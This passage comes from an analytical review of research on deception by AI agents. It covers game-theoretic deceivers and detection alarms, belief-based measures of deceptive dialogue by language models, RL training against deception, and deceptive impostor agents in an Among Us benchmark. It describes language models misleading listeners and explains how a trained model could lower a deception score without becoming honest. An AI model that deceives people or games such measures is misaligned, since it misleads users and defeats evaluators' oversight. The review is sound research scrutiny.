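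The receiver then stops relying on its beliefs about the sender. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer, so neither side earns anything. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation a grim trigger. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the receiver instead plays minimax, choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad.

Refusing money also hurts the receiver, so the threat is most useful if it never has to be carried out. A level 1 sender can deceive the receiver because it can simulate it. That simulation includes the receiver's alarm, so the sender can also foresee when its offers would end the game, which gives it a reason to hold back. The threat works only if the deceiver cares about its own earnings. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) points out that deceivers who will harm others at their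 own expense are probably impossible to deter.

### Did the alarm help?

With the alarm in place, level 1 senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and give more away. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40% when δ was 0.1 and ω was 0.3. When both were 0.3, the sender that insisted on keeping only 0.1 set off the alarm after six rounds.

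A fairer split doesn't always make the receiver better off. Without the alarm, a deceived receiver earns about 0.1 per round. Against the less demanding sender, the best settings doubled this, but some others cut it by more than half. The sender that insisted on keeping 0.5 usually set off the alarm early, and the receiver then earned less than 0.1. Against this sender, the receiver earned more than it would have without the alarm only when both settings were 0.1. The sender also lost heavily, so the ratio could improve even when both earned less.

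The alarm also lowers the receiver's reward when nobody is deceiving it. Against a genuinely random sender, the average reward fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 even at the loosest settings. Whether the alarm helps overall therefore depends on how often the receiver meets deceivers.

### When the deceiver is outwitted

The researchers also used a zero-sum game with two possible payoff tables. The row player may know which table applies, while the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. They play the same table for 12 rounds and see their payoffs only at the end. The numbers below are what the row player wins and the column player loses.

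| Row player's move | Table 1: left, middle, right | Table 2: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

Suppose table 1 applies and the row player knows it. At level −1, it expects the column player to choose at random, so it plays top, which has an average payoff of 2 instead of 0.67. A level 0 column player correctly infers that table 1 applies and plays middle, where it loses nothing.

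A level 1 row player opens with bottom instead. The column player infers that they are playing table 2 and plays left, which would be safe in table 2 but loses 4 in table 1. (The paper's text has the middle column here, but in its payoff table the column that loses 4 is left.) In the simulations, this kind of deception put the row player 7 points ahead on average.

A level 2 column player recognises the bluff, plays right and wins 2 points a round. The level 1 row player has no model of such an opponent and attributes the moves to random error. *ℵ-IPOMDP* gives this row player the alarm. Because the payoffs are hidden, only the pattern check can help, but it is enough because a level 0 column player would hardly ever behave like this. The row player then switches to minimax, which in table 1 means playing top. The worst result of top is 0 rather than −2, and an honest player would also choose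 it. The column player's best response is middle, and both earn nothing. The alarm stopped both agents from deceiving, although the agent it protected had itself been trying to deceive.

### False alarms and over-mentalising

False alarms are predictable from how the checks work. If the limits are the 10th and 90th percentiles, a genuinely random sender will fall outside them about one time in five on each check. The receiver runs two checks per round and never reverses a failure, so the probability of a false alarm grows over the rounds. With both settings at 0.1, that probability stayed below 0.5, but at the strictest settings it came close to 1. The researchers call the mechanism overly aggressive and suggest replacing its yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each type fits.

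Thinking more deeply can also mislead an agent. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) studies a level 2 receiver in the ultimatum game. The receiver did well against a level 1 sender. It saw through the sender's disguise and sometimes pretended to have a higher minimum than it did, which got it better offers.

The level 2 receiver did worse against simple senders. It needed five rounds on average to recognise a genuinely random sender, while a level 0 receiver needed two, because behaviour that looks random might be a trick. It made a more serious mistake with simple bargainers, which open with an offer of zero. A level 1 sender pretending to be random opens with between 0.1 and 0.4, so the receiver decided that the bargainer was genuinely random and accepted most of its offers. Bargainers offer more only after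 a refusal, so the receiver never saw evidence against its belief and earned little, even though the bargainer wasn't trying to mislead it.

Alon and colleagues propose this as a possible model of paranoia, which others have often attributed to a weak theory of mind. Their example is a friend who doesn't wave back. The friend probably didn't see you, but someone who reasons too deeply might conclude that the friend ignored you on purpose, or even followed you there to do it. The evidence comes from simulated agents rather than patients, and the most damaging mistake doesn't fit paranoia well, because the receiver concludes that the sender is random, not malicious. When the agents' choices were much noisier, the level 2 receiver mistook a random sender for a harmless level 1 sender behaving erratically.

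The ℵ-mechanism suggests another route to paranoia. Even a shallow reasoner could become suspicious of everyone if their sense of what is abnormal is too sensitive.

### Does an anomaly mean deception?

The alarm shows only that none of the target's models fits. *ℵ-IPOMDP* assumes that the reason is an opponent of unexpected depth, which is reasonable in simulations where the researchers chose the opponents. In other settings, the target might have wrong expectations about the kinds of agent it will meet, or the opponent might be erratic. An opponent that reasons less deeply than expected can also set off the alarm, and an unusually generous one can too, because the reward check rejects totals that are too high as well as too low.

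A deceiver can also avoid triggering the alarm by imitating a random sender perfectly, but it must then offer 0.5 on average, so it gains very little. The alarm limits how much a deceiver can take over many rounds, whether or not the target's belief is false. It would be less useful in Rescue the General, where a red player could behave like a green one until it was ready to shoot the general. The researchers recognise that the framework still needs a defence against last-minute betrayal.

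### An arms race in depth

If depth of reasoning determines who can fool whom, deceivers and targets both have an incentive to reason one level deeper. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulates this in an evolving society where some agents deceive and others investigate deception. Investigators had to reason one level above the deceivers to dominate them, and the result was a cycle of dominance. Population size and how the agents learned from one another also affected which strategies dominated.

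Other models suggest that the arms race may stop early. Level 3 buyers had little room to deceive a sceptical seller, and level 2 receivers lost money by overestimating simple senders. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) contrasts the harm from over-mentalising with the arms-race view. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), agents with higher cognitive levels have a clear advantage in deception, yet in almost all games, everyone in a stable population has the lowest level.

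Deeper reasoning also takes more computation. According to Alon and colleagues, an agent at level k that considers M possible models of its opponent has to solve M^k planning problems, so ten models require 1,000 problems at level 3. *AVCORP* notes that people mostly reason at first or second order, and therefore recommends that a detector consider what another player wants it to believe, and why. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), deeper reasoning is especially useful in negotiations that are unpredictable or involve incomplete information. An agent would therefore benefit from adjusting its depth of reasoning to each opponent, which Alon describes as an unsolved problem.

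## Do belief measures agree with human judgements?

Even an exactly calculated deception score may not measure what people mean by deception. One check is to compare a score based on the listener's beliefs with ratings from people who read the conversations and judge how deceptive the speaker is. The computer scientist Marwa Abdulhai and two overlapping groups of co-authors have done this, first with short scripted exchanges and then with whole conversations between language models.

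### Regret

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, define deception by what it costs the listener. In their example, Sam is selling a house and tells Luca about some of its features, and Luca has to decide whether to sign up for a showing. Luca starts with some beliefs about the house and updates them using what Sam says and an assumption about how Sam tends to talk, which may be wrong. He then takes whichever action looks best. Sam has deceived him if he does worse than he would have done by acting on his original beliefs:

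regret = reward from acting on the original beliefs − reward from acting on the updated beliefs

Both rewards are totals over the whole interaction. The researchers call a speaker deceptive if regret is positive, neutral if it is zero and altruistic if it is negative. Their printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would give a deceived listener a negative regret, so the version above follows the paper's text.

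The reward can be how well the listener does at the task or how accurate the listener's beliefs are. Suppose Luca gains 3 from visiting a house if it has a garage and loses 2 if it doesn't. There is no garage, but Luca thinks the probability of one is 0.20. Visiting has an expected value of −1, so he would stay at home. If Sam raises the probability to 0.80, Luca goes and loses 2. His task regret is 2, and his belief regret is 0.60 if we measure accuracy by the probability he gives the truth. If Sam only raises the probability to 0.35, Luca still stays at home, so his task regret is zero, but his belief regret is 0.15.

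A statement's effects on the listener's beliefs and outcomes can also have opposite signs. If a nutritionist exaggerates the benefits of exercise, the patient may end up with less accurate beliefs but better health. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues leave open the related question of whether it is deceptive to make someone's beliefs slightly less accurate overall but more accurate on the points that matter for the task.

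True statements can also cause regret. If Sam correctly says that the house has a garage, Luca may visit and find a motorway behind the back fence. Luca would have done better without the conversation, so Sam counts as deceptive whether or not he knew about the motorway. Because the comparison is with the listener's original beliefs, Sobel's objection about sellers who reveal only part of the truth also applies.

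### What 50 people thought

The researchers showed 50 people ten random interactions from each of three scenarios: the house sale, a nutrition consultation and small talk between two colleagues. The formal model chose what the speaker would convey, and a language model put it into words. The participants were asked to rate the speaker's deceptiveness from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each score correlated with their ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

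| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined regret | Ratings by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret matched the ratings better than task regret in every scenario, so the raters seem to have cared more about whether the listener was misled than whether they lost out. But the match was good only for the house sale, where belief regret accounted for 45% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation). In the nutrition scenario, it accounted for only 6%. The researchers suggest that the ratings were noisy because it was unclear how the listener would interpret the speaker.

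The combined score comes from a regression that finds the mixture of the two regrets that best reproduces the ratings. An ordinary regression always does at least as well as the better of the two regrets alone on the data used to fit it, so some of the rise from 0.67 to 0.70 might have appeared even if task regret added nothing. The usual safeguard is to fit the mixture on some of the ratings and test it on the rest, but the three-page paper mentions no such test.

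Fitting only two weights to 500 ratings per scenario should cause little distortion, although ratings by the same person are not fully independent. The gain in the nutrition scenario, from 0.25 to 0.37, is probably too large to be an artefact. If the two regrets were unrelated, a weighted sum of them would reach only about 0.30. The most natural explanation is that they often pointed in opposite directions, as they would if the nutritionist told white lies.

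### Belief misalignment

In the later work, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, drop the listener's reward and score only beliefs. They describe the situation as a list of yes-or-no facts. The distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth is the sum of the errors on these facts, so a listener who is completely wrong about two of them is at distance 2. (This is the L1 distance described earlier, except that each fact counts once instead of twice.) The score is

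belief misalignment = (distance at the end − distance at the start) / number of the speaker's utterances

A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

One of their tasks is again a house sale, with five facts: whether the house is big, and whether it has a garage, a quiet neighbourhood, a basement and a backyard. Suppose the house is small and noisy, with a garage and a basement but no backyard. The buyer wrongly expects a backyard but is right about everything else, so the distance is 1. In four messages, the seller convinces the buyer that the house is big and the neighbourhood is quiet. The distance is now 3, so the score is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.50.

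If the seller had added four more messages about the weather, the score would have been 0.25, even though the buyer would have been just as badly misled. Only the first and last distances count, so a seller who misleads the buyer halfway through and corrects the mistake before the end scores zero. The project's website describes the measure differently, as the distance from the truth over all time steps. That version would include the temporary deception, but it would also count the buyer's original mistake about the backyard against the seller.

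Belief misalignment is similar to the earlier measure, belief regret, since both compare the listener's errors with its errors at the start. Belief misalignment differs mainly in using only the final beliefs and dividing by the number of utterances.

### Sixty conversations

Language models generated conversations for four tasks: the house sale, the nutrition advice, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two agents bargaining over books, hats and balls. Twenty people rated 15 conversations from each task for deceptiveness, again from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the ratings of these 60 conversations with belief misalignment and four other scores.

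| Score | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Net movement of the listener's beliefs away from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Total size of the changes in the listener's beliefs | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Utterances that a language model judges to be intended to deceive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Utterances that a language model judges to be deliberately false | 0.609 |
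| Deception rating | A language model's rating of each utterance's intent to deceive, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

In a worked example, the researchers calculate deceptive regret by adding up the size of every change in belief, regardless of direction. Despite its name, this measure is different from the regret in the 2024 paper. The seller in the example is honest and corrects two of the buyer's mistakes. Belief misalignment correctly gives this seller −0.67, while deceptive regret gives 2.0 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 2.5.

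With only 60 conversations, belief misalignment's lead of 0.05 over deceptive regret is not established. If the conversations are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and 0.60 to 0.84 for deceptive regret. Both scores come from the same conversations, so a test of the lead must account for the correlation between them. Under Williams's test, a standard test that does this, the lead would be significant only if that correlation were about 0.95 or higher, which is unlikely because only one of the scores depends on direction. The evidence for a lead over the deception rating is much stronger, and for a lead over the deception count it is borderline.

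Deceptive regret matched human judgements surprisingly well, given that it can't distinguish correcting someone from deceiving them. Perhaps most changes of belief in these conversations were away from the truth, so ignoring their direction hardly mattered. Or perhaps people judge persuasive speakers to be deceptive. Conversations in which an honest speaker changes the listener's mind a lot would help separate these explanations, since only the second predicts that people would rate such speakers as highly deceptive.

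Each correlation also pools all four tasks. If people found one task more deceptive than the others, a score could correlate with their judgements partly because it was also higher for that task, even if it was poor at comparing conversations within a task.

### A language model guesses the beliefs

The listener in these conversations never reports its beliefs. Instead, another language model reads the conversation and guesses whether the listener thinks each fact is true. Belief misalignment can overstate deception if the listener overreacts to minor cues, and understate it if the listener is sceptical. The researchers acknowledge this but say they avoid both problems because their listener is rational. However, their worked examples suggest that the other model's guesses can be wrong.

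In the charity example, the charity is about to build a community kitchen in Kenya, but it has not yet helped 100 children and lacks the team of staff and volunteers that donors might expect. The charity worker mentions the kitchen in six of seven messages and leaves out the weaknesses. The researchers present the belief misalignment of 0.25 as a success at detecting omission, because the worker leads the donor to believe that the charity has already helped 100 children.

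According to the recorded guesses, however, the donor believed this from the start, so it can't have raised the score. The whole 0.25 comes from two changes in the final guess. The donor supposedly stops believing in the kitchen, after hearing about it throughout the conversation, and starts believing that the charity has high administrative costs, which nobody mentioned. The human raters may well have been right to call the charity worker deceptive, but the score matches their judgement only because of these two changes, which the conversation doesn't explain.

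The nutrition example has a similar problem. The researchers attribute the patient's false belief about carbohydrates to a hedged answer in the nutritionist's fourth message. But the guessed belief had already changed after the first message, which was about protein. The guess was then identical to the list of changes the patient was willing to make, so the model may have confused what the patient wanted with what the patient believed.

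The same confusion may have occurred in the house example. The seller says that the neighbourhood is quiet, and the buyer replies that he would prefer one that isn't. The next guess is that the buyer believes it is not quiet, although he describes it as quiet in his following message.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the faults of other scores, so we can't use them to estimate how often the guesses are wrong. But if such errors are common, the correlation with human ratings can't come entirely from tracking the listener's beliefs.

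Asking the listener directly might not fix this. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* warns that language models may answer inconsistently or have no incentive to report their beliefs accurately. It proposes inferring a model's belief from how it acts when the best action depends on whether a statement is true. After the house conversation, for example, an experimenter could ask the buyer whether to rent a parking space nearby. A buyer who believes the house has a garage should decline.

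### Telling the speaker to lie

A good measure of deception should usually be higher when the speaker is told to lie than when it is told to be honest. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues tried both instructions on eight language models, and their results give 31 pairs of averages to compare. Belief misalignment was higher under the instruction to lie in 16 pairs, higher under the instruction to be honest in 13, and tied in two.

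In the house sale, five of the eight models scored higher when told to be honest than when told to lie. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which averaged 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. The researchers suggest that safety training can override an instruction to deceive, and that asking for honesty can backfire, much as trying not to think of something can bring it to mind.

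Some lies may also have been too obvious to work. If the buyer saw through them, a low score would be correct, because nobody was deceived. But that wouldn't explain why, for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, honest instructions left buyers worse informed than the default instructions did. Errors in the guessed beliefs could explain both results. Distinguishing between these explanations using the human study would require separate ratings for each instruction.

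The paper's headline figures are also hard to interpret. The researchers say that models deceive in about 26% of turns by default, and they report 43% for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. The 43% is a rate of deception in the abstract but a distance from the truth on the website. These are different measures, since a speaker who misleads someone slightly in every message has a high rate and a small distance.

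The scale adds to the difficulty. In the house sale, raw scores mostly fall between −1 and 0.5, and the researchers convert them to a scale from 0 to 1. If the conversion stretches that range evenly, a conversation that leaves the listener's errors unchanged scores 0.67, and a lower score means the listener ended up better informed. Most of the models' house-sale averages are below 0.67, which would then mean that the buyer had learned something true. The researchers report an average of 0.41 across all tasks and describe this as a non-trivial level of deception.

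### Training a model to mislead less

The researchers then used belief misalignment as a training signal, but for the opposite purpose to the bonus in Rescue the General. They trained a small Llama model on about 9,700 house-sale conversations and tested it on 2,400 others. They rewarded some versions for keeping misalignment low, some for succeeding at the task and some for both.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
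|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, for comparison | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Base model before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning for task reward only (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning for low misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the 77.6% reduction that the researchers report. The percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set, so it is no more meaningful than a percentage fall in a Celsius temperature. If the conversion is the simple one described above, the raw score fell from about −0.27 to −0.84, which would mean that the trained model corrected more of the buyer's mistakes per message. That would be an improvement, but it doesn't mean that training removed three-quarters of the model's deception.

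Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although the researchers say there was no significant sacrifice in task performance. If the published spreads are standard deviations across conversations, this fall would be almost four times its standard error with only 100 conversations per model. Training for honesty may not have caused it, because the model trained only for task reward also scored 0.40. This kind of training seems to have hurt performance whatever the goal. Imitating filtered conversations lowered misalignment by about half compared with the instruction-tuned model, with almost no loss of reward.

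### When the target is also the test

The researchers used PPO to train the model to lower belief misalignment, then judged its success by the same measure. The test conversations were new, but they involved the same five kinds of facts as in training, and a language model still guessed the buyer's beliefs. Training would therefore reward any systematic error in those guesses, and the test would miss it.

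A trained seller has several ways to lower the score without becoming much more honest:

- It could learn phrases that lead the guessing model to report accurate beliefs, whatever the buyer actually concludes.
- It could tell the truth about the five facts and mislead the buyer about something else, such as a leaking roof.
- It could say the same true things in fewer messages. Correcting two mistakes scores −1 in two messages but only −0.50 in four.

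The model would not need to plan any of this, because training strengthens whatever happens to lower the score. The results also do not show that it happened. The most direct check would be to collect new human ratings of the trained model's conversations, since belief misalignment may no longer match human judgement once a model has learned to lower the score. Comparing the length of its conversations before and after training would help to rule out the last possibility.

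*Deception in Dialogue*, a retitled version of the work posted on the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) website, gives the same main figures, including the 77.6% reduction.

### Honest mistakes

Belief misalignment also counts an honest mistake, such as Steffi's about the philosophy talk, as deception. The deception count and deception rating at least take intent into account, although they rely on a language model's judgement of it.

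Neither human study was designed to test whether people would agree with the score in such cases. In the house sale, for instance, the seller knows the facts about the house, so a false claim is rarely an honest mistake. People would therefore rate many of these conversations similarly whether they judge deception by intent or by effect. A more informative study would include sincere speakers with wrong information and liars whom nobody believes. If people rated the sincere speakers as honest and the failed liars as deceptive, their ratings would conflict with belief misalignment in both cases.

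## What do belief measures show in language-model agents playing hidden-role games?

Abdulhai and colleagues had a language model guess what the listener in each conversation believed. In a hidden-role game, an experimenter who knows the roles can ask the players directly what they believe and check their answers against those roles. The game stops at set points for discussion and a vote, so the experimenter can easily ask players whom they suspect just before and just after a discussion.

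Most of the language-model agents in these studies have not learned from playing. Researchers give an existing model the rules, a role and a record of the game so far, and ask for its next move. Its developer may have used reinforcement learning to make it a helpful assistant, but it was not trained to win this game. The soldiers in Rescue the General, by contrast, learned the game against opponents that were also learning. If a prompted model fails to mislead anyone, that shows only how that model behaves with that prompt. A policy trained to win might find better ways to mislead, and players trained against it might learn to detect them.

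### How AmongUs-X measures suspicion

Mirakhor's (2026) master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, introduces AmongUs-X, a benchmark covering 21 language models and 8,718 games. In 1,920 of these games, a model played against copies of itself. In the other 6,798, one model played the crew and another the impostors.

Each game has four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. Crewmates do tasks in different rooms, and impostors try to kill them without being seen. The crew wins by finishing every task or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win as soon as the crew no longer outnumbers them, or if time runs out first. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the living players each speak three times and then vote on whom to eject.

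Every living player answers questions before the first speech and again just before the vote. It states the probability that each other player is an impostor and the probability that it will vote for that player. The impostor probabilities don't have to add up to one, since there may be two impostors.

For the 11 models with publicly available weights, Mirakhor also takes a reading from token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. The model receives the question of whether a given player is the impostor, and its belief is

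P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If the model assigns a probability of 0.24 to "yes" and 0.56 to "no", with the rest spread over other words, the belief is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. The companies behind the other ten models do not release these probabilities.

Mirakhor calculates eight measures from the answers and the simulator's records. Two of them use Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that here ranges from 0 to 1.

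| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | Mean squared error of a player's suspicions, counting impostors as 1 and crewmates as 0 (reported as detection skill, 1 minus the error) |
| Deceptive efficacy | Average fall in living crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over a meeting |
| Social influence | Divergence between the other players' average voting intentions before and after a meeting |
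| Belief volatility | Divergence between one player's suspicions before and after, rescaled to add up to one |
| Intra-faction consensus | 1 minus the normalised entropy (spread) of one side's average voting intentions |
| Alibi grounding | Rooms a player both claimed and visited, divided by rooms it claimed or visited |
| Zero-shot coordination | Square root of the product of two numbers: how far apart teammates' rooms are, as a share of the map, and how much their claimed rooms overlap |
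| Objective viability | Harmonic mean of progress (tasks done, or share of the crew killed) and the share of the game survived |

Of these measures, only deceptive efficacy directly measures how well a player misleads others. Social influence is calculated by removing only the player's own vote, so a player who said nothing would score about as highly as one who changed everybody's mind.

### One meeting, in numbers

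Suppose Max is the only impostor and has killed one of four crewmates. The other three, Ana, Ben and Cleo, state how strongly they suspect him. The numbers are invented.

| Crewmate | Suspicion of Max before | Suspicion of Max after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Cleo | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Max's deceptive efficacy is the average of the last column, or −0.10. By this measure, the meeting went badly for him.

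But Max has convinced Ana that Cleo is the killer. Ana now gives Cleo a probability of 0.60 and Ben 0.10, so her mean squared error is (0.81 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 3, or 0.39. She and Max vote for Cleo, Ben votes for Max, and Cleo, who is unsure, abstains. The players eject Cleo by two votes to one, and Max needs only one more kill to win. An average over the crew can be negative even when the impostor has fooled the player whose vote decided the outcome.

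### Ratings and deception

In self-play, all 21 models had negative deceptive efficacy, meaning that, on average, crewmates suspected an impostor more after a meeting than before it. Scores ranged from −0.167 for Gemma-4-31B to −0.005 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Using games between different models, Mirakhor rated 20 of the models separately as crew and as impostors, by the log-odds of their win rate in each role. Crew ratings correlated at 0.81 with detection skill and at 0.83 with how far the crew agreed on whom to eject. Impostor ratings correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy, compared with 0.47 for objective viability. Mirakhor concludes that win-based ratings track detection but miss deception entirely.

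These figures overstate the contrast. The 20 models played only 74 of the 380 possible pairings, and a plain win rate doesn't adjust for opponents' strength. With Bradley–Terry ratings, which do adjust for it, the correlation with detection falls to 0.44, while the correlation with deceptive efficacy stays at 0.19. With TrueSkill, a rating system developed for online games, the correlations are 0.48 and 0.17.

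The figure of 0.22 is also uncertain. Mirakhor's 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.42, but it comes from resampling meetings for the same 20 models. If we treat the models themselves as a sample, the standard formula gives roughly −0.25 to 0.60, which leaves room for a fairly strong relationship. The result also varies with the number of players:

| Game | Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | Impostor rating and objective viability |
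|---|---|---|
| 4 crew, 1 impostor | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5 crew, 1 impostor | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 crew, 2 impostors | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 5 crew, 2 impostors | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Mirakhor writes that survival matters more than deception in all four, but the correlations are slightly the other way round in both single-impostor games.

A similar problem arises in self-play. Mirakhor describes the relationship between impostors' win rates and deceptive efficacy as essentially flat, but the published correlation is 0.65. Most of that correlation probably comes from the crew's detection skill. The same model plays both sides, so a model that is bad at detecting impostors helps its own impostors win and keeps suspicion of them low. When we use the thesis's correlations to hold detection skill constant, the 0.65 falls to about 0.16. This supports Mirakhor's view that winning is poor evidence of deception, but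 not the stronger claim that the two are unrelated.

### How impostors win without misleading anyone

Impostors won about 26% of the self-play games, and the make-up of the game mattered far more than anything they said.

| Self-play game | Crewmates the impostors must remove | Impostors' win rate | Deceptive efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crew, 1 impostor | 3 | 6.5% | −0.090 |
| 5 crew, 1 impostor | 4 | 7.7% | −0.109 |
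| 4 crew, 2 impostors | 2 | 54.4% | −0.059 |
| 5 crew, 2 impostors | 3 | 34.8% | −0.053 |

With two impostors and four crewmates, the impostors can win if each catches one crewmate alone. This may happen before the first meeting, without anyone having formed a false belief about who did it. Impostors can also win by staying alive until time runs out. In either case, an impostor benefits if crewmates don't know its role, but it doesn't need to make them believe anything false.

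Games between different models show the same pattern. Mirakhor had 37 pairs of models play each other in both roles. In 26 of those pairs, the crew did better whichever model played it, so the role usually mattered more than the model.

The correlation of 0.47 between objective viability and winning supports this explanation less than it seems to. An impostor's objective viability combines its survival with the share of the crew it has killed. Killing enough of the crew is one way to win, so some correlation with winning is built into the measure.

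### What a negative score leaves open

Deceptive efficacy compares suspicion of an impostor before and after a meeting, so it also includes the effect of other players' evidence. Mirakhor's conclusion that impostors never successfully deceive anyone therefore doesn't follow from their negative scores. If Ben says he saw the impostor Max near the body, suspicion of Max will rise. Suppose it would have risen by an average of 0.30 if Max had said nothing, but his alibi held the rise to 0.10. The alibi reduced the rise by 0.20, yet Max still scores −0.10. To measure the effect of what Max said, we would have to replay the meeting with him silent or saying something else.

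There is also a theoretical reason to expect scores below zero. As shown earlier, an impostor cannot, on average, mislead a crew that follows Bayes' rule and knows how impostors behave, so the best possible average score against such a crew is zero. Language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but in self-play the crew is the same model as the impostor and so may have some idea how it behaves. The negative scores for all 21 models may therefore reflect how hard the crews are to mislead as much as how poorly the impostors deceive.

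The simulator's design also affects how often impostors give deceptive alibis. After each kill, the program picks a false alibi for the impostor. Before each meeting, it offers three kinds of lie: a safe alibi, an accusation against a crewmate, or a claim to have seen the victim alive elsewhere. It also rejects speeches in which impostors confess or players describe things they could not have seen. With this filter on, 54.6% of impostors' utterances contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. Mirakhor added these rules so that clumsy mistakes, such as confessing to a murder, would not dominate the measurement.

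The program also helps listeners. It checks claims about where players were against its movement logs and can add a note to a listener's prompt saying that it has detected a lie. If that check uses the full logs, rather than only what the listener saw, a false alibi will often expose the impostor who tells it, even when the program supplied the alibi. The negative scores would then partly reflect this check, and the same models might do better in a game without it.

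### Are the stated beliefs calibrated?

Mirakhor grouped crewmates' suspicions into 15 bins and compared the average probability in each bin with how often the suspect was an impostor. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

| Games | Stated probabilities | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 0.009 | 0.012 |
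| Self-play | 0.106 | 0.273 |

Mirakhor concludes from the first row that the models' stated beliefs are faithful, and attributes the larger self-play errors to small samples. But chance can explain very little of the self-play error of 0.273 for token probabilities, because that figure pools 78,838 predictions.

The figures for games between different models look too good. Only 2% to 6% of the predictions in these games concerned an actual impostor, but with one or two impostors among a handful of players, the share should be between 20% and 40%, as it was in self-play. Each game also had about 620 predictions, compared with about 60 for the same kind of data in self-play. The mean squared errors listed beside the calibration results are between 0.012 and 0.033, although the thesis elsewhere gives about 0.19 for the same crewmates.

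These results would all be consistent if the data contained roughly nine trivial entries for every real one, such as zeros for players who were never in question. Adding that many correct zeros to the self-play data would cut its error from 0.106 to about 0.01, close to the reported 0.009. It is unclear from the thesis whether this happened, so for now the self-play row is the safer guide. It suggests that stated suspicions are off by about 0.11 on average, with errors ranging from 0.017 for GPT-5.4-Mini to 0.182 for Llama-3.1-8B.

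The two ways of reading a belief, stated probabilities and token probabilities, also disagree about individual cases. Their correlation in self-play is only 0.34, and the stated probability is higher by 0.084 on average. Mirakhor reports that using token probabilities instead changes the correlations with ratings by no more than 0.04, so the choice matters less for comparing models than for finding out what one crewmate thinks. If a crewmate always overstates its suspicion by the same amount, deceptive efficacy isn't affected, because the error cancels when we subtract one answer from the other.

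### Learned and elicited beliefs

The other half of Mirakhor's thesis uses beliefs differently. It presents BEACON, a method for training agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. BEACON's belief models learn to predict a player's hidden hand from the history of play, using games in which the true hands are available. During training, BEACON samples hands that fit the history and simulates how different partners might continue. The evaluation tests how well the agent plays with partners it has not played with before, and does not ask the agent to report its beliefs.

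Mirakhor suggests using learned beliefs to choose actions and elicited beliefs to audit whether an agent deceives or detects deception. This distinction is useful, but the two measures also estimate different things. Learned beliefs estimate what the history implies, while elicited beliefs estimate what the player reports. An audit could use both, together with the votes. If Ben says he suspects Max at 0.60 and then votes for Cleo, his report, his vote or both need explaining.

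### What the speech itself reveals

AmongUs-X asks for beliefs only at the start and end of a discussion, so it can't show which speech changed a player's mind. Classifying the speeches can show what each player was trying to do. Milkowski and Weninger, whose Among Us agents mostly equivocated, had the language model Gemini label every utterance. Labeling picks up failed attempts as well as successful ones, and it works on old transcripts without interrupting the players.

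This result depends heavily on the labels, however. On a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini agreed with human coders about the type of deception 86% of the time, while two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. If equivocation was as common in the sample as in the full data, two coders assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 84% of the time. The categories also overlap. Milkowski and Weninger define concealment as leaving out relevant facts, which an impostor does in nearly everything it says, yet only 0.7% of deceptive utterances have that label.

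They also found more equivocation in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which they interpret as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that longer games have more meetings, and so more equivocation and more ejections.

Outright falsehoods were rare in Milkowski and Weninger's games, whereas more than half of impostors' utterances in Mirakhor's AmongUs-X contained a deceptive alibi. The two studies count different things and use different models, and one of them also supplied its impostors with lies. Impostors won more often than the crew in Milkowski and Weninger's games, but much less often in AmongUs-X. Both how much language models lie in this game and how well their lies work seem to vary from one study to another.

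### What a proposal is worth

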